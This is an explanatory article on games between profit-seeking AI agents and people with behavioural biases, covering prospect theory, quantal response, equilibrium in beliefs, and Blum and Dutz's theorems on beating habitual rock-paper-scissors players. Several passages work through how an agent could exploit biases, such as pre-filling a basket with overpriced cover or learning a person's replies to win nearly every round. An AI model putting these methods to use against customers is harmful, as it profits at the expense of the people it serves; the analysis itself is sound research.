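# Games between AI agents and people with behavioural biases: exploitation, correction and safeguards

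## The basic ideas: games, biases and two models of a player

Behavioural economists have documented many ways in which people depart from the textbook account of rational choice. People feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size, give small chances too much weight, and in repeated contests fall into patterns that an attentive opponent can learn. Game theory is the study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Both subjects apply when an AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal) sells to, bargains with or competes with a person, and its goal is to increase its own payoff.

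Suppose an AI agent runs the checkout page of a phone shop and can offer buyers a year's cover against a broken screen. A repair costs 200 and one screen in twenty breaks, so the cover costs the shop 10 on average. The agent sets the price and decides whether the cover is an extra that the buyer can add or an item already in the basket that the buyer can remove. A buyer who compares average costs would pay no more than 10 either way. Under the most widely used model of how people handle risk, a typical buyer would pay up to about 16.50 to add the cover and up to about 42.50 to keep it if it was already in the basket. A profit-seeking agent could try to capture the difference between those prices and 10.

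### A game and its equilibrium

A game is noncooperative when each player chooses for itself, with no binding agreements. The mathematician John Nash gave such games their basic theory; in Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Matching pennies is about the smallest example that is still interesting. Two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails at the same moment. Even wins if the coins match and Odd wins if they differ. Even's payoff stands first in each cell:

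| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Odd shows heads, Even's best response is heads. Odd then does better by switching to tails, Even's best response to that is tails, and Odd does better by switching back to heads. One player can always gain by switching, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

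The solution is a mixed strategy, which means choosing among the actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Odd shows heads with probability q. Heads then earns Even q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and tails earns 1 − 2q. These are equal only when q = 1/2, and the same calculation for Odd also gives 1/2. When both players choose by tossing a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided players may use mixed strategies. His proof requires each player's payoff to be linear in the probabilities. This condition does not hold under prospect theory, so a game with biased players may have no such equilibrium.

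Equilibrium play protects a player, but in matching pennies it earns nothing extra. A player who tosses a fair coin averages zero against any opponent. If Odd shows heads 60 per cent of the time, Even can keep tossing the coin and average zero, or show heads every round and average 0.2 per round. Always showing heads gives up the protection, since Odd may notice and switch to tails. Much of the argument about AI agents and biased people concerns this kind of gain and how long it lasts once someone starts exploiting the bias.

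### The expected-utility player

The standard model of a rational player, and the usual model of the AI agent, is a player that maximises expected utility. For an action that leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, expected utility is

$$EU = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \dots$$

where u(x) is the worth of outcome x to the player. For a trading or selling agent u is often just money. The player computes this sum for every available action and takes the largest. Probabilities enter as they are, and outcomes count as final amounts, so it makes no difference whether somebody describes a price as a discount or a surcharge.

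Perfect rationality, in the sense of always maximising expected utility, is an idealisation even for machines. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey, found no agreed definition of a rational agent within AI research and calls perfect rationality unrealistic in most environments. Time, computing power and information are all limited. Researchers still use the model because it describes what designers are aiming for. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour has the highest average reward.

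### Prospect theory

The common model of the person comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who first stated it in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Modellers now mostly use the revised version in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), which handles gambles with any number of outcomes.

A prospect-theory player does not look at final amounts. It starts from a reference point, the outcome from which it counts gains and losses, and often this is simply the status quo. Writing x for the distance from the reference point, the value of an outcome is

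$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent 0.88 makes each further unit matter a bit less, so a gain of 200 is worth about 1.84 times as much as a gain of 100, rather than twice. The factor 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, usually written λ, and it means that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

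Probabilities also change on the way in. A probability p counts as a decision weight, with one curve for gains and another for losses:

$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}} \qquad w^-(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}}$$

For gains, a 5 per cent chance has a weight of 0.13, an even chance 0.42 and a 95 per cent chance 0.79, so small chances count for more than their probability and large ones for less. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is the weight of the chance of getting at least that much minus the weight of the chance of getting strictly more. The weight of a loss is calculated the same way, from the chances of losing at least that much and of losing strictly more.

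Suppose this player is offered an even chance to win 110 or lose 100. The expected value is 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100 = +5, so a player that maximises expected money accepts. The prospect-theory player values the gain at 110^0.88, about 62.6, and gives it a weight of 0.42. The same player values the loss at −2.25 × 100^0.88, about −129.5, and gives it a weight of 0.45. The weighted total is 26.3 − 58.8, or about −32, so this player refuses.

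These parameters are medians from a small experiment with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. Tversky and Kahneman paid each student a flat 25 dollars for three one-hour sessions, in which they chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts on a computer. In the raw choices, the median student wanted a possible gain of 101 dollars to accept an even chance of losing 50, and 202 dollars to accept an even chance of losing 100, a ratio of about two to one. The fitted formulas imply more loss aversion than this. With the parameters above, the possible gain would have to reach about 274 dollars before an even chance of losing 100 became acceptable. Simulations that use the standard parameters therefore model a player who is somewhat more loss-averse than the median student.

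Later work puts the coefficient slightly lower. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. With that mean, the gamble above scores about −25, so the person still refuses it.

When the phone cover is sold as an extra, the buyer compares a sure loss, the price, with a 5 per cent chance of losing 200. Both are losses, so λ cancels out and loss aversion plays no role. The buyer will pay up to about 16.50, more than the expected loss of 10, because the buyer gives the 5 per cent chance a weight of 0.11. This agrees well with the students' choices: the median student treated a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 dollars as equal to a sure loss of 8. Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1979 that overweighting small probabilities helps to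 explain the appeal of both insurance and gambling.

If the cover is already in the basket and the buyer comes to regard being covered as normal, the reference point moves, although the risk and the repair bill stay the same. Removing the cover is then a gamble with a likely small gain (the price) and an unlikely large loss (200 less the price). Because loss aversion applies and the buyer gives the 95 per cent chance of the gain a weight of only 0.79, the buyer keeps the cover at any price up to about 42.50. With the lower loss-aversion coefficient from Brown and colleagues, the limit is still above 37.

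So a lot depends on where the reference point is set, and prospect theory gives little guidance on that. Tversky and Kahneman themselves wrote that no formal theory of framing was available, so modellers have to pick a rule. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates games between expected-utility agents and prospect-theory players with the 1992 parameters. It tries several reference points: a running average of the player's own past payoffs, a running average of the opponent's payoffs, and the payoff the player expects from the game. Each implies a different psychological claim. For example, a person who measures success against an opponent's winnings may count a profit as a loss if the opponent has won more.

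### Errors, short reasoning and habits

Prospect theory describes a player with unusual values who nonetheless always picks the option that scores highest by them. Real choices are noisier than that. Quantal response is the standard way to model the noise: better actions are more likely, but not certain. In its usual form, the logit, the probability of choosing action A over action B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,(\pi_A - \pi_B)}}$$

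where π is an action's expected payoff and η is the player's precision. (Many authors write λ for precision as well, which invites confusion with loss aversion.) With payoffs of 2 and 1 and a precision of 1, the player picks the better action 73 per cent of the time and the worse one 27 per cent. At a precision of zero the choice is a coin toss, and as precision grows it approaches a best response. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, stress, the formula makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones: widen the gap between the payoffs from 1 to 3, and the share of mistakes falls from 27 to about 5 per cent. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this into an equilibrium concept, in which all players choose noisily and all correctly anticipate one another's noise.

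People also reason only a few steps ahead. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

The largest experiment of its kind shows how much these two additions matter. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 different games with two players and two actions each. They scored every theory on a scale where 0 per cent is random guessing and 100 per cent is the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same data. Nash equilibrium scored 24 per cent, while a level-1 player with quantal-response noise and some aversion to risk scored 82 per cent. The participants got no feedback between games, so the results describe first attempts rather than experienced play. The games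 also paid only gains, so the data provide little evidence about loss aversion.

People often show habits when they play a game repeatedly. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play 300 rounds each in groups of six, with random pairings every round. Over a whole session, the students' choices were close to equilibrium play, with 36 per cent rock, 33 per cent paper and 32 per cent scissors, but their choice in each round depended on the result of the previous one. After a win, they tended to repeat the winning action. After a loss, in all but the lowest-stakes version, they tended to switch to the action that would have beaten the opponent's last one. Repeating an action after a win and switching to any other action after a loss is called win-stay lose-shift.

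The habit did no harm within the groups, where average earnings were at or slightly above the equilibrium level. But an opponent who knew about it could exploit it. After beating rock with paper, for example, the opponent could expect scissors next and play rock to beat it.

*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) defines several such habits exactly. A myopic best responder plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's last action. A player under the gambler's fallacy believes that the opponent's least-used action is "overdue" and plays the best response to it. A follow-the-leader player chooses the action that would have earned most against everything the opponent has done so far. The paper assumes that players always obey their rule, but people are less consistent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found a statistically detectable link between the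 result of one round of rock-paper-scissors and the player's next action in only 36 of the 90 people whose play it analysed.

Language models also had the habit, in 63 of 126 runs. Zheng and colleagues had both groups play a simple bot that repeated its action after a loss and, after a win, switched to the action it had just beaten. On average, people finished 6.4 wins ahead of the bot and the models finished 6.4 wins behind it. The six models, which included GPT-4o and o1, are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the figures don't show what an agent can do now. They do show that a machine is not necessarily an expected-utility player.

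### Exploitation and correction

Exploitation means using a person's bias to gain at that person's expense. An agent does this when it slips the phone cover into the basket at 40 and the buyer keeps it, paying four times its average cost, but would have turned it down at that price if it had been offered as an extra. Correction means using knowledge of the bias to bring about the choice the person would make without it. The same agent could leave the cover out of the basket and tell the buyer that one screen in twenty breaks and a repair costs 200, so the risk comes to about 10 a year. Profit alone does not make a sale exploitative, since even an unbiased buyer has good reason to pay 12 or 15 for the cover if they could not find 200 in an emergency.

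Both definitions depend on knowing what the person would choose without the bias, and economists disagree about whether that can be clearly determined. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them, for example 10 per cent of 25 dollars for certain in place of a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars. The same distortions appeared in both, often equally strongly. This evidence suggests that loss aversion and probability weighting are largely mistakes people make when a problem is complicated, and that a clearer explanation should reduce them.

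A re-analysis of the same data, *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, attributes the result to the 75 per cent of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25 per cent largely valued the mirrors correctly and still treated the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that Oprea's findings support probability weighting and loss aversion, that complexity partly causes both, and that both are still irrational.

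The dispute hardly matters for exploitation, because the buyer overpays on either account, but it matters a great deal for correction. If people who fully understand a gamble still dislike a loss twice as much as they like an equal gain, an agent that steers them towards the higher average payoff is overriding a preference rather than correcting a mistake.

Researchers hold three positions on what happens when the two kinds of player meet. Some argue that agents built to maximise their own payoff will find and exploit people's biases, even if nobody instructs them to. Sceptics answer that people are harder to exploit than the theory suggests, because they differ from one another, choose partly at random and change their behaviour once they start to lose. A third group accepts that machines can learn a person's biases, and wants designers to use that knowledge to correct them.

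## What equilibrium looks like when one player is biased

Whether an AI agent can profit from a person's bias depends partly on the equilibrium the game reaches once both sides understand it. Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists does not extend to prospect-theory players, so economists had to revise the concept of equilibrium before they could work out how much a bias hurts the player who has it.

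### Why a biased player may refuse to mix

Suppose a player chooses action A with probability m and action B otherwise. For an expected-utility player, the value of this mixture is just the average of the two values:

$$V(\text{mixture}) = m\,V(A) + (1-m)\,V(B)$$

If actions A and B are equally good for a player, so is every mixture of them. Nash's proof relies on this. In a mixed equilibrium, each player has to randomise with the probabilities that leave the opponent indifferent, and a player who is indifferent between A and B will accept any probabilities.

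The formula follows from an assumption called independence. Under this assumption, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, if the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, examined games whose players violate it. An equilibrium still exists under a weaker condition, that no player ever ranks a mixture of two lotteries below both of them. Players who follow prospect theory sometimes violate this condition too.

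Crawford's counterexample is a game in which one player pays the other. Both choose A or B at the same moment. If both choose A the payer hands over a, if both choose B the payer hands over b, and if they differ no money moves. The amounts a and b are positive and unequal:

| | Payer chooses A | Payer chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner chooses A | +a, −a | 0, 0 |
| Winner chooses B | 0, 0 | +b, −b |

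The winner wants to match and the payer wants to differ, so one of them can always gain by switching and no pair of fixed choices is stable. An equilibrium would need both players to mix. But a payer who always prefers one of the pure actions to any mixture will never mix, so the game then has no Nash equilibrium, even if the other player is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

The standard prospect-theory parameters produce such a payer. Suppose a is 4, b is 1, the reference point is zero, and the payer expects the winner to choose A with probability 0.146. Choosing A then carries a 14.6 per cent chance of losing 4, and choosing B an 85.4 per cent chance of losing 1. Both actions score −1.62 under prospect theory, so the payer is indifferent between them. If the payer tosses a fair coin to choose, there is a 7.3 per cent chance of losing 4, a 42.7 per cent chance of losing 1 and a 50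 per cent chance of losing nothing. This scores −1.78, worse than either action alone, because halving a small probability of loss reduces its weight by less than half, from 0.21 at 14.6 per cent to 0.14 at 7.3 per cent.

By contrast, when the winner is indifferent between the two actions, the winner prefers the coin toss to either one. Each action scores about 0.69 and the coin toss 0.76, because the same overweighting now applies to a small chance of a large gain. So prospect theory doesn't imply a general dislike of mixing. Experiments have also found both preferences. In one early study that Crawford cites, people ranked two lotteries and a random mixture of them, and 45 per cent of the rankings were inconsistent with expected utility. Of those, 59 per cent put the mixture above both lotteries and 41 per cent put it below both. Later experiments found a roughly equal split.

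Matching pennies still has an equilibrium when a player hates mixing. If the other player tosses a fair coin, nothing the player does can change the odds of winning, so the player has no reason to object to mixing. This happens because each payoff appears equally often in every row and every column of the table. Crawford calls such cases extremely rare, and changing one payoff slightly is enough to destroy the equilibrium.

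Waldner and colleagues simulate what they call Crawford's counterexample, but in their version the row player gets 2 when both players choose A and −1 when both choose B. That negative payoff gives the game a pure equilibrium in which row chooses A, column chooses B, and neither gains by switching. The simulated agents settled on fixed actions. Waldner and colleagues read this as confirming Crawford's argument, but it confirms very little in a game with a pure equilibrium.

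### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's repair starts by dropping an odd requirement in Nash's definition. If an opponent cannot tell whether I will choose A or B, Nash equilibrium requires me to be equally uncertain, since I am supposed to be randomising. Crawford quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who said of matching pennies that "each player knows very well what he himself will do" but puts even odds on what the other will do.

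An equilibrium in beliefs is a pair of probability distributions. P\* describes what the column player expects of the row player, and Q\* describes what the row player expects of the column player. Each distribution may put weight only on choices that are best responses:

$$P^* \in \operatorname{co}\Big\{\arg\max_{p}\, V(p;\, Q^*)\Big\} \qquad Q^* \in \operatorname{co}\Big\{\arg\max_{q}\, W(P^*;\, q)\Big\}$$

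V and W are the two players' preferences, and the expressions in braces are their sets of best responses, both pure and mixed. The symbol "co" (for convex hull) adds every average of the members of the set. If A and B are both best responses but no mixture of them is, the opponent can still believe that the player will choose A with any probability between 0 and 1. This fills the gap that broke Nash's proof, and no player has to choose a mixture they dislike. Crawford proved that every finite game of complete information has an equilibrium in beliefs as long as preferences are continuous. If players never rank a mixture below both of the choices it combines, equilibrium in beliefs is the same as Nash equilibrium.

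Suppose that the winner in the counterexample is an AI agent that maximises expected money and the payer is the person described above. The AI is indifferent when the payer chooses A with probability 0.2, since 4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8. The payer is indifferent when the AI chooses A with probability 0.146. These two probabilities are the equilibrium in beliefs. If the payer were unbiased, both would be 0.2.

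So the person's bias changes what the AI does, but not how often the person is expected to make each choice. This is because each player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium are the ones that keep the *other* player indifferent. The bias is also harmless here, because the AI collects 0.8 on average whichever action it takes, as it would from an unbiased payer.

The repaired equilibrium requires players to know the game and each other's preferences, including any biases, and their beliefs must be correct and commonly known. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extended an existing account of what players must know from expected utility to a large class of other preferences. An AI agent meeting a customer for the first time knows far less than this. The definition also does not specify which action a particular person will take. It fits best when the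 agent faces many people, some of whom choose A and others B, and the agent's belief is about the proportions.

Phillip Leclerc's doctoral thesis (2014) extended the idea to prospect theory. This is harder because a player's reference point may depend on what the player expects to earn, which depends on how everyone plays. According to Waldner and colleagues, who restate the theorem, an equilibrium in beliefs exists in every finite simultaneous game of this kind if each player's reference point varies continuously with play and stays within fixed bounds. In such an equilibrium, the players' strategies produce the same reference points that led them to choose those strategies.

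Keskin (2016), in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*, offers other repairs, defining two kinds of mixed equilibrium and one kind of correlated equilibrium and proving that finite games have them. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. A traffic light is the usual example. For expected-utility players, any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the set of them is connected. Soham Phade and Venkat Anantharam showed in 2019 that for prospect-theory players the set can consist of separate pieces. Waldner and colleagues suggest that this may complicate learning. A player who adjusts in small steps might be unable to move from one equilibrium to another without leaving the set.

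### Which predictions survive

Many games never needed mixing, and their predictions mostly carry over. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Waldner and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting leaves a player one unit better off whatever the other does, a prospect-theory player with a fixed reference point also defects. This player still prefers more to less, so loss aversion and probability weighting do not change the choice. Leclerc found the same, whatever the reference point, for games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating actions that are always worse than another action.

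The result depends on how prospect theory is extended from lotteries to games. Economists usually prefer the 1992 version because, for lotteries, it never selects an option that is plainly worse than another. But Metzger and Rieger (2018) found that in their framework for games, the 1992 version can select a dominated strategy, meaning one that another strategy beats whatever the opponent does, while the 1979 version does not select purely dominated strategies.

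Pure equilibria remain equilibria for a similar reason. A player who knows what the other will do has no probabilities to misjudge, and a lower payoff is also worth less to that player when measured against any fixed reference point. Leclerc showed that pure equilibria also stay the same when the reference point is the payoff a player expects in equilibrium.

A bias can change how easily people reach an equilibrium, even when it leaves the equilibria themselves unchanged. In the stag hunt, two hunters each earn 3 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter earns nothing and the other earns 2. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, whether or not the players are biased. An expected-utility player hunts the stag when the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. A prospect-theory player with a reference point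 of zero needs to be about 74 per cent sure, and is therefore harder to persuade to switch from hares to the stag.

### A game in which the bias costs money

Bias has more effect in games where the only equilibrium is mixed and one side's gain isn't simply the other side's loss. The economist Jack Ochs devised a good example for experiments in 1995. Give a person the winner's payoffs from the game above, and give an AI agent a prize of 1 whenever the two choices differ:

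| | AI chooses A | AI chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses A | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Person chooses B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let q be the probability that the AI chooses A. An unbiased person earns 4q on average from A and 1 − q from B, so the two payoffs are equal when q is one fifth. The AI wins when its action differs from the person's, so it is indifferent between A and B when the person chooses A half the time. At these probabilities, the person averages 0.80 and the AI 0.50.

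Now give the person prospect-theory preferences with a reference point of zero. Action A offers 4 with probability q and action B offers 1 with probability 1 − q. The denominator of the weighting function is the same for q and for 1 − q, so it cancels, and the person is indifferent when

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{0.61} = \frac{1}{4^{0.88}}$$

Since 4^0.88 is about 3.39, this gives a q of about 0.12. The person still chooses A half the time, because that keeps the AI indifferent. The person's average payoff, ½ × 4q + ½ × (1 − q) = 0.5 + 1.5q, falls from 0.80 to about 0.68. The AI's payoff stays at 0.50.

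The loss comes from probability weighting. At the old value of q, the person gives too much weight to a 20 per cent chance of winning 4 and would always choose A. The AI's best response would be B, so in equilibrium the AI must choose A rarely enough that the person no longer prefers A, even when overweighting the chance of winning 4. The curve of the value function has the opposite effect, because 4 feels like only 3.39 times as much as 1. On its own, it would have raised q to about 0.23 and the person's payoff to 0.84.

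So a bias can cost one player money without enriching the other. The person loses 0.12 because the two players now reach the outcome that pays 4 less often, and none of that loss goes to the AI. By the definition in the previous section this isn't exploitation, since the agent gains nothing at the person's expense. An agent's profits are therefore a poor guide to whether the people it plays against are losing money.

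These figures assume that the person simply picks an action. A person who treats a coin toss as an option will like it, as the winner did in Crawford's game. In equilibrium, q is then about 0.14 and the payoff about 0.71. This is a Nash equilibrium in the ordinary sense, which seems to conflict with Leclerc's conclusion, as Waldner and colleagues report it, that Ochs's game has no Nash equilibrium for prospect-theory players.

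### How much depends on the reference point

Leclerc's own equilibrium in beliefs for this game has a q of about 0.05, which would cut the person's payoff to about 0.58. Waldner and colleagues quote the figure without the reference point behind it. Here is what different reference points give with the standard parameters, for a person who picks one action or the other:

| Reference point | AI chooses A (q) | Person's average payoff |
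|---|---|---|
| None (unbiased person) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0, winning nothing | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| The person's expected payoff | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 1, the smaller prize | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 4, the larger prize | 0.08 | 0.61 |

No reference point produces 0.05. The lowest value comes from a reference point of 4, and reference points above 4 or below zero don't produce a lower one. Leclerc must have used different parameters or applied the formulas differently.

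With a reference point of 1, or one equal to the expected payoff, the biased person does better than an unbiased one. If the smaller prize counts as normal, choosing A usually feels like a loss, so a loss-averse person needs a better chance of the 4 before A becomes acceptable. In equilibrium, the AI therefore has to choose A a quarter of the time. It still earns 0.50.

Whether the bias helps or hurts people in this game therefore depends on their reference point, which nobody observes directly. A modeller will conclude that the bias hurts them if the reference point is assumed to be zero, but that it helps them if the reference point is assumed to be what they expect to earn. The rules and payoffs of the game don't determine which assumption is right.

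Theorists have tried to remove some of the modeller's freedom to choose the reference point by deriving it from the equilibrium itself. In Shalev (1997), the reference point is what a player anticipates, and the equilibrium fulfils that anticipation. Shalev finds that more loss aversion can move the players' payoffs in different directions. *On Loss Aversion in Bimatrix Games* (Driesen, Perea and Peters, 2010) compares three ways of setting the reference point within the equilibrium. One of them, taken from Shalev, makes it depend on a player's beliefs about the opponent's strategy. Deriving the reference point is tidier than picking a number, but the modeller still has to choose how to derive it.

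*Noncooperative Games With Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (2025) covers a wider class of games, with uncertain payoffs and any number of players. It proves that equilibria exist in these games and defines a "Price of Irrationality" to measure the loss caused by the players' biases. Ochs's game gives some reason for caution with any such measure, since a change of reference point alone can turn the loss into a gain.

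### Equilibrium with errors

Quantal response equilibrium instead keeps ordinary payoffs and lets both players make errors, which each allows for in the other. It is a fixed point in which each player's choice frequencies, errors included, are the response the model predicts to the other's. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists. As the errors shrink to zero, it approaches a Nash equilibrium. In almost every game, following this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium, which helps when a game has several.

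McKelvey and Palfrey tested the idea on Ochs's game, using the choices of people who had played it against each other for 52 rounds. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recomputed their estimates and obtained the same fitted frequencies:

| Rounds | Row chose A | Fitted | Column chose A | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 17–32 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
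| 33–48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Nash equilibrium predicts 0.50 for row and 0.20 for column throughout. Row players chose A more than half the time for 48 rounds, presumably because A has the big prize. But in a mixed Nash equilibrium a player's own prize affects only the *opponent's* behaviour, so raising row's prize from 1 to 4 should leave row's behaviour unchanged. With noisy choice, the bigger prize directly makes row more likely to choose A, and the fitted frequencies show this effect. Nash equilibrium fits best in the last four rounds, although four rounds are little evidence.

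Prospect theory does worse on these data. With a reference point of zero, it predicts that column players choose A 12 per cent of the time, which is further from the observed 29 to 39 per cent than the Nash equilibrium prediction. A reference point of 1 gives a closer prediction of 25 per cent. No reference point explains the row players' choices, because the theory always predicts that they choose A exactly half the time. Column players have only one prize to win, so they are indifferent only at that frequency, whatever their biases.

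The better fit should be discounted somewhat. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game, so no data could refute it. The logit version is easier to refute because it uses a single precision for both players, which allows only a thin curve of possible outcomes, and it predicts row's choices rather badly in the first 16 rounds. But McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the precision separately for each block of rounds, and the estimates rose and fell before becoming practically infinite at the end.

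These were also games between two people, and an AI agent might make no errors. Suppose that only the person is noisy. If the person chooses A more than half the time, the AI always plays B, which makes B the better action for the person. If the person chooses A less than half the time, the opposite happens. In equilibrium, the person must therefore choose A exactly half the time. A logit chooser does that only when both actions have the same expected payoff, so q is again one fifth. Errors alone therefore don't lower the person's equilibrium payoff in this game, which stays at 0.80 however noisy the choices are.

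Errors do serious damage when a person must move first and the opponent can see the move. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, model a defender who divides a budget between two sites before an attacker picks one of them. In their example, the chance that an attack succeeds falls exponentially with the money spent on the site. With a budget of 10 and two equally valuable sites, the best split is 5 and 5, and the attack succeeds about 0.7 per cent of the time. If the defender mistakenly chooses 4 and 6, the attacker picks the weaker site and succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time. The attacker gains what the defender loses, and a more precise defender is more likely to choose the best split.

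Even in Ochs's game, the person is protected only if they go back to choosing A half the time. In rounds 33 to 48, row players were still choosing A 61 per cent of the time. An AI agent playing column that knew this could choose B every round and average 0.61 instead of 0.50. The person would then average 0.39, less than half of the 0.80 they would average in equilibrium.

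## The case that AI agents will exploit human biases

Those who expect AI agents to exploit people think that opportunities like the one in Ochs's game, where the person chose A too often, are common, and that an agent working for its own payoff will find them. Two sets of theorems show how large these opportunities can get, one for people with predictable habits and the other for buyers who misweight probabilities.

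### Predictable play loses

Blum and Dutz study an exploiter that starts with almost no information. An agent and a person play the same game over many rounds. Both choose from the same actions, and each round ends in a tie or a win for one player. Every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The person knows which action beats which, but the agent doesn't. After each round, the agent sees only what the person played, not who won.

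Even so, the agent can avoid losing on average. In 2010, Michal Feldman, Adam Kalai and Moshe Tennenholtz published a method called Copycat. It keeps the number of rounds in which the agent plays paper against rock close to the number in which it plays rock against paper, and does the same for every other pair of actions. The agent's average payoff then approaches zero, which is the most it can guarantee against a person who plays the equilibrium strategy. But Blum and Dutz prove that the agent can win nearly every round against a person with a fixed habit.

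In rock-paper-scissors, a myopic best responder always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's last action. There is no last action in round 1, so in this example the person opens with rock.

| Round | Agent | Person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | tie |
| 2 | paper | paper | tie; agent notes that paper beats rock |
| 3 | scissors | scissors | tie; agent notes that scissors beats paper |
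| 4 | rock | rock | tie; agent notes that rock beats scissors |
| 5 | scissors | paper | agent wins |
| 6 | paper | rock | agent wins |
| 7 | rock | scissors | agent wins |

The agent plays each action once and records the reply. Since the person always replies with a winning action, after four rounds the agent has a complete list of what beats what. It played rock in round 4, so it expects paper in round 5 and looks up what beats it. From then on it wins every round. In a game with n actions, learning takes n + 1 rounds.

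A person with the gambler's fallacy, who plays the best response to the agent's least-used action, takes a little longer to beat. The agent wins every round from round 3n onwards, which is round 9 in rock-paper-scissors. It first plays rock, paper and scissors in turn. In round 3 scissors is the only action it hasn't used, so the person plays rock. The agent then plays paper, scissors and rock, and in round 6, when rock is its least-used action, the person plays paper. From these two replies the agent learns that rock beats scissors and paper beats rock. It plays rock and paper once more each, which makes scissors its least-used action. From round 9 it always plays paper and wins, because scissors remains its least-used action and the person keeps playing rock.

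Blum and Dutz have similar results for other habits. Against one version of win-stay lose-shift, in which the person also shifts after a tie and goes through the actions in a fixed order, the agent wins all but at most 13 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, however long the game lasts. If the person stays after a tie, the agent wins all but at most 8. They also cover follow-the-leader players, who choose whichever action has earned the highest average payoff so far. These players are harder to exploit because they weigh the agent's whole history, so the agent has to repeat one action many times to change their choice. The number of rounds the agent needs to learn the winning replies can then triple with each extra action in the game.

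### Why prediction alone is not enough

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the winning reply, since the person's next move is fairly easy to predict. The agent can list every possible table of payoffs, together with every order in which the person might break ties, and predict whatever the majority of the list implies. After each round it strikes out the entries that were wrong. Every mistaken prediction removes at least half of the list. With three actions the list starts at 118,098 entries, so the agent makes at most 16 mistakes. (The list grows so fast with the number of actions that this is only practical for tiny games.)

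But a list entry can predict the person perfectly and still misstate who wins. Blum and Dutz construct a game with six actions in which the agent foresees every move of a myopic best responder, yet ties a third of the rounds and loses the rest. The agent has picked a payoff table that fits everything the person has done but shows the agent winning every round. It never discovers the error because it never sees a payoff. The method in the table above avoids this problem because the agent gets the person to demonstrate the winning replies.

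Few real agents have this limitation. A trading program has access to its profits, and a program built to play rock-paper-scissors is given the rules, so either can exploit a person if it can predict what that person will do. In that respect, an agent could do more than the theorems imply.

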